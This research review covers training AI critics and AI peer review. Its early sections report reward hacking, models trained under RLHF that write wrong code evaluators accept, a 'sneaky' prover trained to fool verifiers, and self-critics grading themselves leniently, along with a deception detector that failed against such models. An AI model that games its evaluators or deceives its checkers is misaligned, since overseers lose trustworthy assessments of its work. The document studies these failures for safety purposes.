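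The remedy, called ECHO, trains the critic alongside the author. The author attempts a task and receives a score. The critic reads the attempt and the score and writes eight critiques, and the author tries again with each one. The critic's reward depends on how much the score improves, and improvements to attempts that were already nearly perfect count for more. Training then updates both models using the same attempts.

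The table shows scores for an author with 4 billion parameters on four kinds of task.

| Task | No critic | Frozen critic | Critic trained alongside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online shopping | 82.4 | 83.6 | 90.0 |
| Household tasks | 87.5 | 85.8 | 91.3 |
| Simulated science experiments | 79.1 | 68.6 | 82.9 |
| Answering questions by searching | 33.3 | 40.3 | 47.3 |

Judging by these scores, freezing the critic lowered performance by 8.3 points on average, though the paper reports a drop of 9.25. On two of the tasks, the author model scored lower with a frozen critic than with no critic. With a 7-billion-parameter author, this happened only on the science experiments.

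Li and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro diagnose failures from early, middle and late training to see whether the author's mistakes changed. The common causes shifted, most clearly in shopping and search. In shopping, the frozen critic did well at first and fell behind later, as expected if it had gone stale. But the frozen critic appears to have been the untrained base model, so some of the difference may come from training the critic at all, rather than from keeping it up to date. Freezing a critic halfway through its training would separate the two effects.

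### Trusting the critic only when tests agree

Cao and He (2026), in *ExecuCritic*, also train author and critic together, but they let test results decide how much the critic's opinion counts. The author writes eight programs for each problem, and a sandbox runs the tests. The critic writes a short critique of each program and then gives a probability that it passes. The author's training signal for program i is

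A_i + 0.5 × ρ × S_i

where A_i reflects whether the program passed compared with the other seven, S_i is the critic's score on a similar relative scale, and ρ is the rank correlation between the scores and the test results for those eight programs. If the critic ranks the programs as the tests do, ρ is high and its scores add detail that a plain pass or fail lacks. If its scores have nothing to do with the results, ρ is near zero and the author learns from the tests alone.

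On six programming benchmarks, the full method solved an average of 48.3% of problems. It solved 45.2% when the author was trained without the critic's scores, and 46.0% when those scores counted at full strength regardless of the tests. Most of the benefit therefore came from using the tests to decide how much the critic's scores should count. During training, the correlation between the critic's scores and the test results rose from 0.18 to 0.71.

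This method can't make the critic better than the tests. If a program passes every test but has a security hole, the critic learns to call it correct. The correlation is also undefined when all eight programs fail, which is when the author most needs advice. Cao and He report no reward hacking, but they acknowledge that the method needs executable tests for every training problem.

### When both models share an error

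Training an author and a critic together doesn't guarantee that they correct each other. Suppose both treat a certain statistical test as suitable for small samples when it isn't. The author uses the test and the critic approves. If the model that rewards the critic makes the same mistake, neither the author nor the critic is rewarded for changing, and more training only makes the error more consistent.

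Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe this risk in their survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. An evaluator reduces many qualities to one score, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can receive the same reward. Training then doesn't favor the valid proof, and the fabricated argument may be easier to produce. They argue that authors and evaluators that adapt to each other often settle on such blind spots instead of removing them. This is a hypothesis about why reward hacking happens, and the survey doesn't include its own experiment to test it.

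The three successful updates may have worked because they brought in information that neither the author nor the critic had produced. Lin's team added results from real experiments, Han's refitted the critic to answers that a program had checked, and Cao and He used software tests. None of these updates shows that retraining a critic would help if its new labels came only from other models. Li and colleagues point out that the author and critic in ECHO learn from the same external scores, so both could pick up any errors in them.

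### When people are the evaluators

People are harder to retrain than models, and an author can learn their blind spots without interacting with them. In the programming half of Wen and colleagues' study, wrong programs became more convincing after training. The researchers had first observed that evaluators typically checked code by writing two or three simple tests. To imitate this, they gave full reward during training to any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

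This reward's correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts. After training, the author produced more programs that were partly wrong but passed every test the evaluators wrote. The programs were also harder to read and contained fewer of the common mistakes that people look for. The evaluators' error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%, even though they could run the code and earned more for correct verdicts.

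Besides the technical faults described earlier, Chandna and colleagues point out in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the author could write at most 384 tokens per program, which may have pushed it towards dense code that people found hard to read. When they put the main faults of the reading task back into their repaired version, the newer model still didn't game the reward, although it barely learned to answer correctly, so the original result may also have depended on the older model or on other details of the set-up.

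The programming result is still a believable example of a narrower problem. If an author trains against two easy tests and evaluators use similar ones, the author can learn to pass both sets without solving the task.

### Training an author to be easier to check

Training an author model against a checker can also make its work easier for people to judge. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tested this on school mathematics problems with known answers. They first trained an author model only to get the answers right. It became accurate, but people with limited time found its solutions hard to check.

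They then set up a game between a large author, the prover, and a smaller checker, the verifier. In each round, the verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from earlier rounds. The prover then trains to write solutions that the verifier rates highly, with a reward for correct ones in its "helpful" role and for incorrect ones in its "sneaky" role. Incorrect solutions that the verifier rated highly in one round become labelled examples of wrong solutions for training the verifier in the next.

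Over the rounds, the verifier became harder to fool. People also got better at judging the helpful solutions, even though no people took part in the training. But they got worse at judging the sneaky ones, so the method also produces a model that is good at deceiving people.

The game has two advantages that most training against a critic lacks. Because the correct answers are known, a helpful solution earns more when it is right than when it is only persuasive, and the prover, in its sneaky role, keeps searching for the verifier's weaknesses. Kirchner and colleagues analysed an idealised version of the game in which the verifier commits to its strategy first. They proved that a stable outcome exists exactly when the helpful prover can always be correct and convincing while no sneaky prover can get a wrong answer accepted. The proof assumes that the provers can use any strategy, which real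 models can't.

Making the helpful prover's solutions easy to check left it less accurate than the author trained only for correct answers, a loss the researchers call a legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) describes a way to avoid this. A fixed model solves the problem, and a second model learns to rewrite the solution so that it is easier to verify. This kept the system's accuracy and seemed to make the solutions clearer, but the researchers left measuring the effect on people to future work.

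### When the author is its own critic

A model can write a draft, criticise it, and then train on its own verdict. This takes few resources, but it makes both problems worse. The false belief that caused an error can also keep the model from noticing it. The model might therefore catch 72% of flaws in other authors' work but almost none of those that come from its own misunderstandings, which would then pass on the first attempt.

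A model trained to raise its own scores for its work can do so by improving the work or by grading more leniently. The same weights produce and grade the work, and leniency is usually easier to learn. Using a frozen copy of the model as the critic prevents the grading from becoming more lenient, but the copy can become outdated and the author can learn its weaknesses.

An outside check on the verdict is a better safeguard. A separate verifier also scored each proof from DeepSeek's proof-writing model, so the model lost reward if it praised a bad one. In ExecuCritic, the author and the critic share most of their weights, but each has its own small set of trainable weights. This worked slightly better than using two separate models (48.3% against 46.9%), so sharing weights evidently did no harm there, but the tests, not the critic, decided which programs were correct. Neither result shows what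 happens when a model's own critique is the whole reward.

### Signs of trouble and what to do about them

The clearest warning sign is a critic's score that keeps rising while real results don't, which developers can see only if they measure some real results during training. By step 96 of Lin's fixed-list run, the predicted reward was about 2 points above the real one, on a scale from −6 to 6. In the updated run, the gap was 0.85 at step 96 and 0.17 at step 128.

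It is most useful to check the drafts the critic rates highest, because training is about to make drafts like them more common. Lin and colleagues compared this with checking the same number at random. The author's proposals improved the models by an average of 17.1 units when the researchers had tested the top-rated proposals, and by 10.8 when they had tested a random selection. Between steps 40 and 96, the researchers needed only 69 extra experiments to support predictions for more than 14,000 proposals.

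Another sign is that the author's work becomes strangely uniform. In the fixed-list run, one change to the training settings of a small chatbot model rose from about 30% to 79% of the proposals for that model. GPT-6-sol had predicted that the change would help, but it did harm. In the updated run, the researchers tested seven such proposals and found that five made the model worse, and the share fell to 8%. Chandna and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they reran the original reading experiment, where about 98% of the trained author's answers were whichever letter that run had settled on. Counting repeated answers, phrases or methods is easy and doesn't require knowing which work is correct.

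When the evaluators are human, developers can have experts check a sample of approved work without a time limit to see whether the rate of wrong approvals is rising. They shouldn't rely on a detector trained on deliberately deceptive models. Wen and colleagues tried one that reads a model's internal activity. It was almost perfect at spotting a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed code when given a hidden cue, but no better than chance at spotting the errors that Wen and colleagues' own training had produced.

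Stopping training early limits the damage when nobody can update the critic. Many developers also penalise the author model for moving too far from its original version. In Gao's experiments, this penalty had about the same effect as stopping earlier and gave no better quality for the same amount of change, though the researchers warn that this may depend on the settings. Larger reward models and more training data gave better results before the decline. Both are worth having, but the collapse in Han's work shows that a better critic is not enough if it stays fixed and the author can optimise against it directly.

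Updating the critic has the best support, provided that the new labels come from real outcomes. Where tests exist, developers can also reduce the critic's influence whenever it disagrees with the tests, as Cao and He do. A separate author model trained to produce convincing wrong answers can find the critic's weaknesses before the real author does, but developers need known answers to label its output and should keep it away from users.

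Developers should also record how many drafts an author tried before one passed. If a critic catches 90% of flawed drafts, an author who submits five independent flawed drafts has a 41% chance of getting at least one approved. An evaluator who sees only the approved draft will therefore trust it too much.

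## How many planted errors AI reviewers find in research papers

Two studies from November 2026 measured how many planted errors AI reviewers (critics that read a whole paper) find in papers from three fields. The best reviewer in each field found 71% to 81% of the errors. In psychology, all eleven reviewers missed the same seven of 100 errors.

### Twelve reviewers and 357 errors

Zubeldia and colleagues used 15 astrophysics papers and 15 machine-learning papers that appeared after the tested models' training data ended, so no model could have memorised the originals. They made three altered copies of each paper. Each copy contained four errors, one of each type in the table, and the severity varied between copies. One paper had too few equations to alter, which left 357 errors.

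The percentages are the shares of subtle, clear and blatant errors found, averaged over all the reviewers except two very weak ones.

| Type | Subtle example | Blatant example | Astrophysics | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citations | A quoted result changes from 14.3% to 16.5% | An upper limit becomes a lower limit | 9%, 13%, 24% | 22%, 31%, 52% |
| Numbers | A constant of 360 becomes 370 in one place | Two shares of a whole add up to 115% | 54%, 59%, 72% | 57%, 70%, 71% |
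| Mathematics | A minor term changes sign | A formula is plausible but wrong | 47%, 40%, 59% | 55%, 59%, 64% |
| General | A typo | The abstract contradicts the results | 54%, 41%, 69% | 71%, 45%, 81% |

The type of error mattered more than its severity. In both fields, reviewers found subtle numerical errors more often than blatant citation errors.

Some of the twelve reviewers were single models that read each paper once, with either a one-sentence request for a referee report or about 6,000 words of instructions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, ran Claude Opus 4.7 and could use software. Skepthical, the study's own critic, combines models from three companies with tools that check particular kinds of claim. The next table shows the percentage of errors that each of seven reviewers found, first for astrophysics and then for machine learning.

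| Reviewer | Citations | Numbers | Mathematics | General | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skepthical | 47 / 53 | 80 / 91 | 74 / 78 | 82 / 84 | 70.6 / 76.7 |
| GPT-5.5, long instructions | 18 / 58 | 80 / 91 | 76 / 91 | 73 / 84 | 61.3 / 81.1 |
| Claude Code, long instructions | 27 / 60 | 91 / 87 | 71 / 71 | 56 / 76 | 61.0 / 73.3 |
| Opus 4.7, long instructions | 21 / 58 | 79 / 84 | 55 / 78 | 58 / 69 | 53.3 / 72.2 |
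| GPT-5.5, one sentence | 22 / 29 | 80 / 80 | 74 / 78 | 67 / 69 | 60.5 / 63.9 |
| Opus 4.7, one sentence | 9 / 13 | 56 / 56 | 33 / 40 | 49 / 67 | 36.7 / 43.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, one sentence | 4 / 0 | 13 / 4 | 2 / 11 | 27 / 29 | 11.9 / 11.1 |

Given the same one-sentence prompt, GPT-5.5 found about 50 percentage points more of the errors than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Part of this gap comes from what each model looks for when the prompt doesn't specify. The long instructions raised Gemini's total by 25 points in astrophysics and 40 in machine learning. A 471-word prompt that only named the four types of error, with brief examples, gave the other models most of the same benefit. With that prompt, GPT-5.5 found 68.9% and 76.1% of the errors in the two fields, results statistically indistinguishable from Skepthical's.

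These prompts named the types of error that the researchers had planted, an advantage that an evaluator can't count on. Skepthical's list of numerical checks includes percentages that should add up to 100 and constants that should stay the same throughout a paper. The team froze Skepthical before choosing the astrophysics papers, but Skepthical's totals may still overstate how well it finds unexpected kinds of error.

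The two weak reviewers were small open models fine-tuned on review data, and they found between 1% and 3% of the errors. One of them, OpenReviewer-8B, was trained on about 79,000 reviews for machine-learning conferences, yet it did no better on machine-learning papers than on astrophysics papers. Conference reviewers may rarely point out that two numbers disagree, so a model that imitates them wouldn't learn to either. Small size probably doesn't fully explain the low scores, since the even smaller PaperCritic competed with large models on a different test.

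### What each tool added

Running code helped Opus 4.7 find errors in astrophysics papers. With the long instructions, it found 12 percentage points more of the numerical errors and 16 points more of the mathematical ones in Claude Code, where it wrote and ran 21 Python scripts, than it did without tools. The gain disappeared in machine learning, where the papers had fewer equations and numbers to check. With only the one-sentence request, Claude Code wrote no scripts and found fewer errors than Opus 4.7 did without tools.

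In Skepthical, two models separately list the numerical statements in a paper, and only statements on both lists are checked further. A third model rereads each passage to confirm the number, and fixed Python code then does the arithmetic, such as adding up a table row. Of the 36 numerical errors Skepthical found in astrophysics papers, 27 were identified in the part of its reviews that reports these checks.

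Computer algebra contributed less. Skepthical extracts a paper's main equations and uses mathematical software to test whether the two sides are equal, whether a limit holds and whether the units match. The report on these checks included only 7 of the 31 mathematical errors that Skepthical found. Models reading the whole paper found most of the others. The algebra also doesn't reveal a wrong starting formula when the derivation from it is correct, so Skepthical has another model compare starting formulas with their standard form.

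Fetching the cited papers gave Skepthical a large lead in finding citation errors in astrophysics, but none in machine learning. It selects up to thirteen statements that rely on other work, downloads the cited papers and has a model compare the statements with them. In astrophysics it found 47% of the citation errors, while no other reviewer found more than 27%. In machine learning, a knowledgeable reader could reject more of the errors without opening the source (14 of 45, compared with 4 of 45 in astrophysics), and the models' knowledge of the literature also seemed better there. When the citation check missed an error, it was usually because Skepthical had not selected the statement. Claude Code could have downloaded the same papers but never did.

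A Skepthical review cost $2.41 and took about 24 minutes, compared with $0.55 and about two minutes for a single model with long instructions.

### False alarms on unaltered papers

On the clean copies, fewer than 10% of most reviewers' complaints were clearly false. The rate was higher for the two small models, and it was 11.5% to 22.7% for single models given long instructions in machine learning. The short prompt worked very well for GPT-5.5, but in astrophysics 17.1% of its complaints under that prompt were false, compared with 3.4% under the long instructions.

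Complaints about mathematics were the least reliable. Across the stronger reviewers, 30% of these complaints were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. But Zubeldia and colleagues judged them with Skepthical's own mathematics checker, so any errors in the checker would distort these rates and could favour Skepthical.

On machine learning papers, the long instructions cut GPT-5.5's total complaints from 131 to 69 but its false complaints only from 12 to 9, so the share that were false rose from 9% to 13%.

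### One hundred errors in psychology papers

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. The models found nearly all of the first set, so Litvak made the errors subtler, often by deleting text. For example, Litvak removed a statistical transformation that one paper's meta-analysis needed, and deleted the sentence in another paper explaining how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

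GPT-5.5 with extra reasoning caught 71 of the errors, the most of any system. Reviewer3, a commercial service, caught the fewest, at 30. Refine.ink, another commercial service, caught 57 at about $50 a paper, compared with about 30 cents for a GPT-5.5 review. Litvak warns that a gap of a few errors means little with a sample this small.

The systems that caught more errors generally made more comments. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, about seven for each planted error it caught, and Reviewer3 made 125, about four for each. Nobody checked whether the comments that didn't match a planted error were right, so the study has no false-alarm rate. A model decided which comments matched, and Litvak checked only some of those decisions by hand.

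### What the reviewers miss together

All eleven systems together caught 93 errors, 22 more than the best one alone. To see how much their misses overlap, suppose that the systems were independent, so that whether one caught an error had nothing to do with whether another did. The chance that all of them miss an error is then the product of their individual miss rates:

0.29 × 0.34 × 0.40 × 0.40 × 0.41 × 0.43 × 0.44 × 0.48 × 0.58 × 0.64 × 0.70 ≈ 0.00015

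If the eleven systems had missed errors independently of one another, together they would almost certainly have caught all 100. The best three would have caught about 96 between them, more than all eleven actually caught.

The same calculation works for two other tests. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* covers planted errors in papers from eight subject areas. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team on its open language models, includes a test on real errors in mathematics papers.

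| Test | Reviewers | Best one | All together | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak | 11 | 71% | 93% | 99.98% |
| *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* | 6 | 71.6% | 83.3% | 99.3% |
| *K2-Horizon* | 11 | 77.4% | 90.0% | 99.9% |

Adding other models helps in every test, but much less than it would if their misses were unrelated. One reason is that some errors are harder than others for every model. In the mathematics test, all eleven models missed 72 of the 717 errors, compared with about one expected if their misses were independent, and all eleven found 32, compared with none expected. Models with similar training may also tend to miss the same errors, and these totals don't show how much each cause contributes. In the psychology test, seven errors that no system could catch would be enough to explain the result, even if the systems' misses on the other 93 were independent.

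Adding a different model helps find more errors than running the same one again. When Litvak ran the general-purpose models three times, the repeats found no additional errors. Different methods may help even more. In astrophysics, whether Skepthical caught a numerical or citation error was almost unrelated to whether Claude Code did (a correlation of about 0.04).

*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a similar case with newer models. Twelve rounds of checks with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no errors in a draft proof. OSVerify, a separate checking system running the older GPT-5.6 Sol, then found an error that affected three places. This case was hand-picked as a success for OSVerify, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

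Pooling reviews also combines their false alarms. The eleven systems in the psychology test made 3,641 comments, about 364 per paper before removing duplicates. An evaluator would need a way to merge and rank the comments before reading any.

### Errors of omission

In the psychology test, all seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had deleted the details of preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data. The deleted passage also stated that the paper reported every measure, manipulation and excluded participant. Without that statement, readers can't rule out that the researchers tried many analyses and published only the ones that worked, so a careful reviewer would ask about it.

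Many sound papers lack such a statement, so a missing one is weaker evidence of a problem than a wrong number. The systems also caught some of the other deletions, but the study doesn't give a separate catch rate for omissions.

Other work does suggest that models are generally weak at spotting omissions. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, cites a benchmark called AbsenceBench that gave models an original document and an edited copy. The models' F1 scores were 86% to 99.5% for spotting insertions but fell by 56.9% on average for deletions. One proposed explanation is that the attention mechanism in these models compares pieces of text, and a gap contains no text to compare. Marking the gaps with placeholders helped. Doctors in another experiment caught omissions about as often as other errors, so human reviewers may not share this weakness.

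A real paper has no original to compare it with and no placeholders, so an evaluator could instead give the AI reviewer a list of what that kind of paper should contain and ask about each item separately. In one example from *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, an LLM judge approved a clinical note after a single overall reading but identified what was missing when it checked the note fact by fact.

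### How planted errors differ from real ones

Small planted edits can be hard to find even though they often introduce a contradiction. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, the best system caught 85% of flaws in experimental design or analysis but only 47% of small edits to equations and numbers. The models ran without extra reasoning, which may have lowered their scores on the mathematics.

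Some errors are hard to find because the reviewer has to think of comparing two particular things. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *When Figures Disagree with Text*, gave six older models 31 papers in which human reviewers had found a figure that contradicted the text. In one, a set-up received text according to the caption but a photograph according to the diagram. The AI reviews mentioned the flawed figure 61% of the time but identified the contradiction only 3% of the time. In a separate run, naming the figure without saying that anything was wrong raised the identification rate from 4% to 20%. A general instruction to check for contradictions didn't help, and neither did letting the models choose which figures to check. These percentages are probably too high, since human readers confirmed only 10 of 19 successes that the model graders had accepted.

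Models also make mistakes when they only have to choose the sounder of two versions of a proposal. On pairs from Ebadian and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 chose correctly in both presentation orders 78% of the time, where guessing would score 25%. One model preferred a design that leaked information to the method under test because the proposal disclosed the leak. The researchers had removed pairs that several models found easy, and they estimate that 14% of the remaining pairs are invalid, so the models' true accuracy may be higher.

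Real errors seem harder to find than planted ones. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) planted 1,164 contradictions in 257 AI papers. Their reviewer, based on Claude Sonnet 4, caught over 70% of those that contradicted a main claim, counting an error as caught if any of four reviews mentioned it. On withdrawn papers, it matched the authors' stated reason for withdrawal only 16% of the time, or 26% under a looser standard. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the withdrawn papers were mostly in theoretical mathematics and physics, and some of the stated reasons were vague.

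The models in the two main studies are also several generations old. The mathematics test in *K2-Horizon* includes newer ones and uses 717 errors in 200 papers, mostly errors that the authors corrected in later versions. GPT-6 Astra found 77.4% of them, compared with 54.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 53.8% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 51.9% for Claude Fable 5.1. It also found 45 of the 47 serious errors, which were those that needed an essentially new proof, left the paper without a major result or had no known repair.

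Some of GPT-6 Astra's lead may come from reporting more problems, since the test doesn't penalise false alarms. It reported about 15 per paper, while the other models reported between 2 and 7. Even so, it found every listed error in only 46% of the papers, and in just 12% it also described each one correctly and gave it the right severity.

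## AI reviews of real papers compared with human reviews

Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in an ordinary research paper, so studies have to evaluate AI reviews of real papers in other ways. Some ask judges whether the AI review or the human one is better, some have experts rate each criticism, and some count how many of the human reviewers' criticisms the AI review also makes. The results conflict, largely because these methods measure different things.

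### Claude against paid experts

The most favourable result for AI comes from two Harvard researchers, King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. They used 124 draft papers from rapidPeer, a service that pays outside experts to review papers before their authors submit them to a journal. The experts wrote 134 reviews between 2019 and 2026. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated their review as high or very high quality, so this was a demanding comparison for the AI.

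Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each paper twice, first with the experts' instructions and no tools, then with a prompt written for it and web search. GPT-5.5 then compared each AI review with a human one. It decided which of seven areas, such as methods, framing or figures, applied to the paper, then ranked the two reviews overall and in each area, and gave each a score from 0 to 10. GPT-5.5 judged every pair in both orders, and a review won only if it ranked higher both times (Dolan, 2026, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*).

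King and Worthington report that the AI review ranked higher in 87% to 100% of pairs, depending on the judge and the area. GPT-5.5 first ranked the reviews overall without seeing the papers, so it couldn't check whether the criticisms were true. When it was given the papers, it still ranked the AI review higher in at least 132 of the 134 comparisons. The AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the experts' rate.

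A model may prefer text written by other models. To test this, the researchers rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style, and the AI reviews kept their lead. Turner (2026) reports in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that three former journal editors, who didn't know that AI had written any of the reviews, also preferred the AI reviews in 26 of 30 judgements.

Those 30 judgements cover only ten pairs of reviews. The biologist Heng Li also objects that editors who haven't studied a paper as closely as its authors or reviewers can't judge a review's scientific depth (Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*). RapidPeer asks reviewers for comprehensive, constructive advice and tells them not to focus on whether a paper suits a particular journal, so the result applies to helping authors improve a draft. Turner argues that an accountable person should still decide what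 to publish. King and Worthington did not measure whether papers improved after their authors read the reviews.

### One AI review for every conference paper

AAAI, a large AI conference, received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes how each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review got one AI review, labelled as such, alongside at least two human ones. The AI reviews contained no scores or recommendations. The system examined each paper in five stages, from its story to its significance, and could run code and search the web. It then criticised and revised its draft review. Producing all the AI reviews took less than a day and cost under $1 per paper.

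Authors and committee members then rated AI and human reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. The AI reviews did better on six of nine questions. They led most on identifying technical errors (by 0.67 points), followed by raising points the respondent hadn't considered (0.61). But respondents thought the AI reviews put more emphasis on minor issues (0.38), contained more technical errors of their own (0.22) and made slightly more wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11).

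Of the committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found something a human reviewer would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed something a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it changed their view of the paper. In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI was bad at judging a paper's novelty and importance.

The survey was voluntary, and everyone knew which reviews were the AI's. Authors gave 575 responses about AI reviews, covering at most one paper in 40. These authors were more favourable to AI than the committee members were.

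Li nevertheless concludes that authors and reviewers generally prefer human reviews. He cites a journal study by Lemberger and colleagues in which authors rated human reviews higher on everything except clarity and politeness. The AAAI survey doesn't fit that conclusion well, but Li notes that AAAI's authors could ignore the AI's comments, whereas journals usually require authors to answer every point. Li has seen an AI produce more than 30 points about one paper. At 20 minutes per reply, answering 30 would take ten hours, even if most were trivial.

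### Experts rating single criticisms

People who choose between whole reviews may be responding to length or tone. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) split the reviews of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals into 2,960 individual criticisms. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours rating criticisms of papers in their own fields. The table shows the average share of each reviewer's criticisms that the scientists considered correct, and the share they also considered significant and well supported.

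| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human, but more of their correct criticisms mattered. In the last column, only GPT-5.2's lead over the best human is statistically significant. Human reviews had no limit on criticisms and averaged nearly nine per paper, while the AI reviewers could make at most five. The limit probably helped them, because they could leave out their weaker points. When two scientists rated the same criticism, they agreed on its significance only 60% of the time.

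The "correct" column seems to contradict King and Worthington, who found fewer incorrect claims in AI reviews than in those by paid experts. King and Worthington used a newer model, but also a different test. They checked claims against the manuscript, which exposes misreadings. Kim's scientists could also reject a criticism that fitted the text but was based on a misunderstanding of how the field works. Such misunderstandings were one of the three main causes of the AI reviewers' incorrect criticisms, along with losing track of long papers and exaggerating minor issues.

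### Results that favour people

King and Worthington mention two journal studies with opposite results. On 119 articles in the medical journal *BMJ Open*, human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. For 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors rated reviews without knowing which were written by AI. They rated those by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini above the human ones on five of seven criteria. A third study is planned to cover 200 submissions to four BMJ journals, and its early results, presented at the Peer Review Congress, also favoured AI on some criteria, including constructiveness (4.00 against 3.00).

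The large study least favourable to AI reviewers appeared in December. Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) describes how Yuxiang Wei and colleagues had eight models from different families review 1,404 submissions to machine-learning conferences. The eight reviews combined left out 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had identified. The panel's ratings agreed with independent human ratings about as well as the ratings of 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would. When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ratings.

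| Study | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|
| King and Worthington | GPT-5.5 or an editor prefers the review | AI far ahead |
| Biswas and colleagues | Authors and committee members rate it highly | AI ahead on six of nine questions |
| Cardiology journal | Editors rate it highly | AI ahead on five of seven criteria |
| Kim and colleagues | Experts accept each criticism | AI less often correct than the best human, but more often significant |
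| *BMJ Open* | It raises detailed and varied points | People ahead |
| Wei and colleagues | It repeats the human reviewers' criticisms | AI misses 33–47% |

AI reviews do best when a judge rewards thorough, well-organised technical advice. They do worse when they are judged on the range of points they raise or on agreement with human reviewers. Most of these results are compatible, because a review can give thorough advice and still raise a narrow range of points or disagree with human reviewers.

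### How little human reviewers agree

A 33–47% gap is less surprising given that human reviewers also leave out most of each other's criticisms. Kim and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to match criticisms, counting two as the same if they concerned the same problem in the same part of a paper. A human reviewer's criticism had a match in another human's review 25.8% of the time, and in a single AI review 27.1% of the time.

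If each additional human reviewer independently made 25.8% of the first reviewer's criticisms, three of them would together make 1 − 0.742³, or 59%. Wei's panel of eight models made 53% to 67%. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different papers and matching methods, but it suggests that the panel covered about as much as a few additional human reviewers would.

The human criticisms that AI reviewers miss are also weaker on average. In the study by Kim and colleagues, three AI reviewers together made 46.3% of all the human criticisms, but 59.2% of those that experts considered correct, significant and well supported. Of the AI reviewers' own criticisms, 26% matched nothing in the human reviews. Experts considered 82% of these correct, and 48% met all three criteria, the same share as for the best human reviewers. An AI reviewer scored on agreement with human reviews gets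 no credit for such criticisms.

Human decisions are an equally weak standard. In 2014 and 2021, the machine-learning conference NeurIPS had two committees independently review about 10% of its submissions. Each time, one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. If each committee accepts a quarter of the papers, then each accepts 12.5% that the other rejects, and they agree on the remaining 75%. An AI reviewer that rejected every paper would also agree with either committee 75% of the time.

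In another of Wei's experiments, nine models made decisions on papers after reading either the AI reviews or the original human ones. With AI reviews, all nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers, compared with 5.8% with human reviews. But the conference had based its decisions on those same human reviews, which made it easier for models that read them to match its decisions, so the result doesn't show that the AI reviews led to worse decisions.

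Comparing AI reviews with human decisions can still reveal a strong bias toward acceptance. Verma (2026), in *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?*, describes a study in which six OpenAI models reviewed 137 papers from a 2017 language-processing conference. Four accepted nearly all the papers, while o3 and GPT-5 accepted about two-thirds. The conference accepted less than 25% of all submissions. The rate for these 137 papers may have been higher, but a reviewer that accepts nearly everything doesn't help an editor choose between papers.

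The clearest disadvantage of an all-AI panel is that its reviewers repeat each other. A randomly chosen pair of criticisms from two human reviewers of the same paper matched about 3% of the time, compared with 21% for two AI reviewers. AI reviews had about four criticisms each, so a criticism in one had on average almost one match in another. Replacing one of three human reviewers with an AI hardly reduces the variety of criticism, but replacing all three reduces it more. For 83% of the human criticisms, the three AI reviewers commented on the same part of the paper, but they made the same criticism only 46% of the time.

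### Errors that authors have admitted

Teo and colleagues argue that researchers should test whether AI reviewers detect errors instead of whether they imitate human reviews. Researchers can plant errors in papers for the reviewers to find. They can also use errors that a paper's authors have acknowledged or that led to a retraction, as in the SPOT benchmark, introduced in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025). These lists of errors may be incomplete, and a critic can get credit for identifying the flawed theorem even if it explains the flaw incorrectly.

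The best score on the benchmark in 2025 was 21.1%. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler et al., 2026) reported much higher scores on a subset of 29 errors in equations or proofs from 26 papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of these errors in a single reading, and Google's Paper Assistant Tool (PAT), using the same model, found 89.7%.

The tool divides a paper into overlapping sections and gives the harder ones more computation. Separate agents examine each section with access to the whole paper, and a final agent merges their reports and uses web search to check for invented claims. In one paper on Banach spaces, the single reading missed a false claim, while the tool built a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

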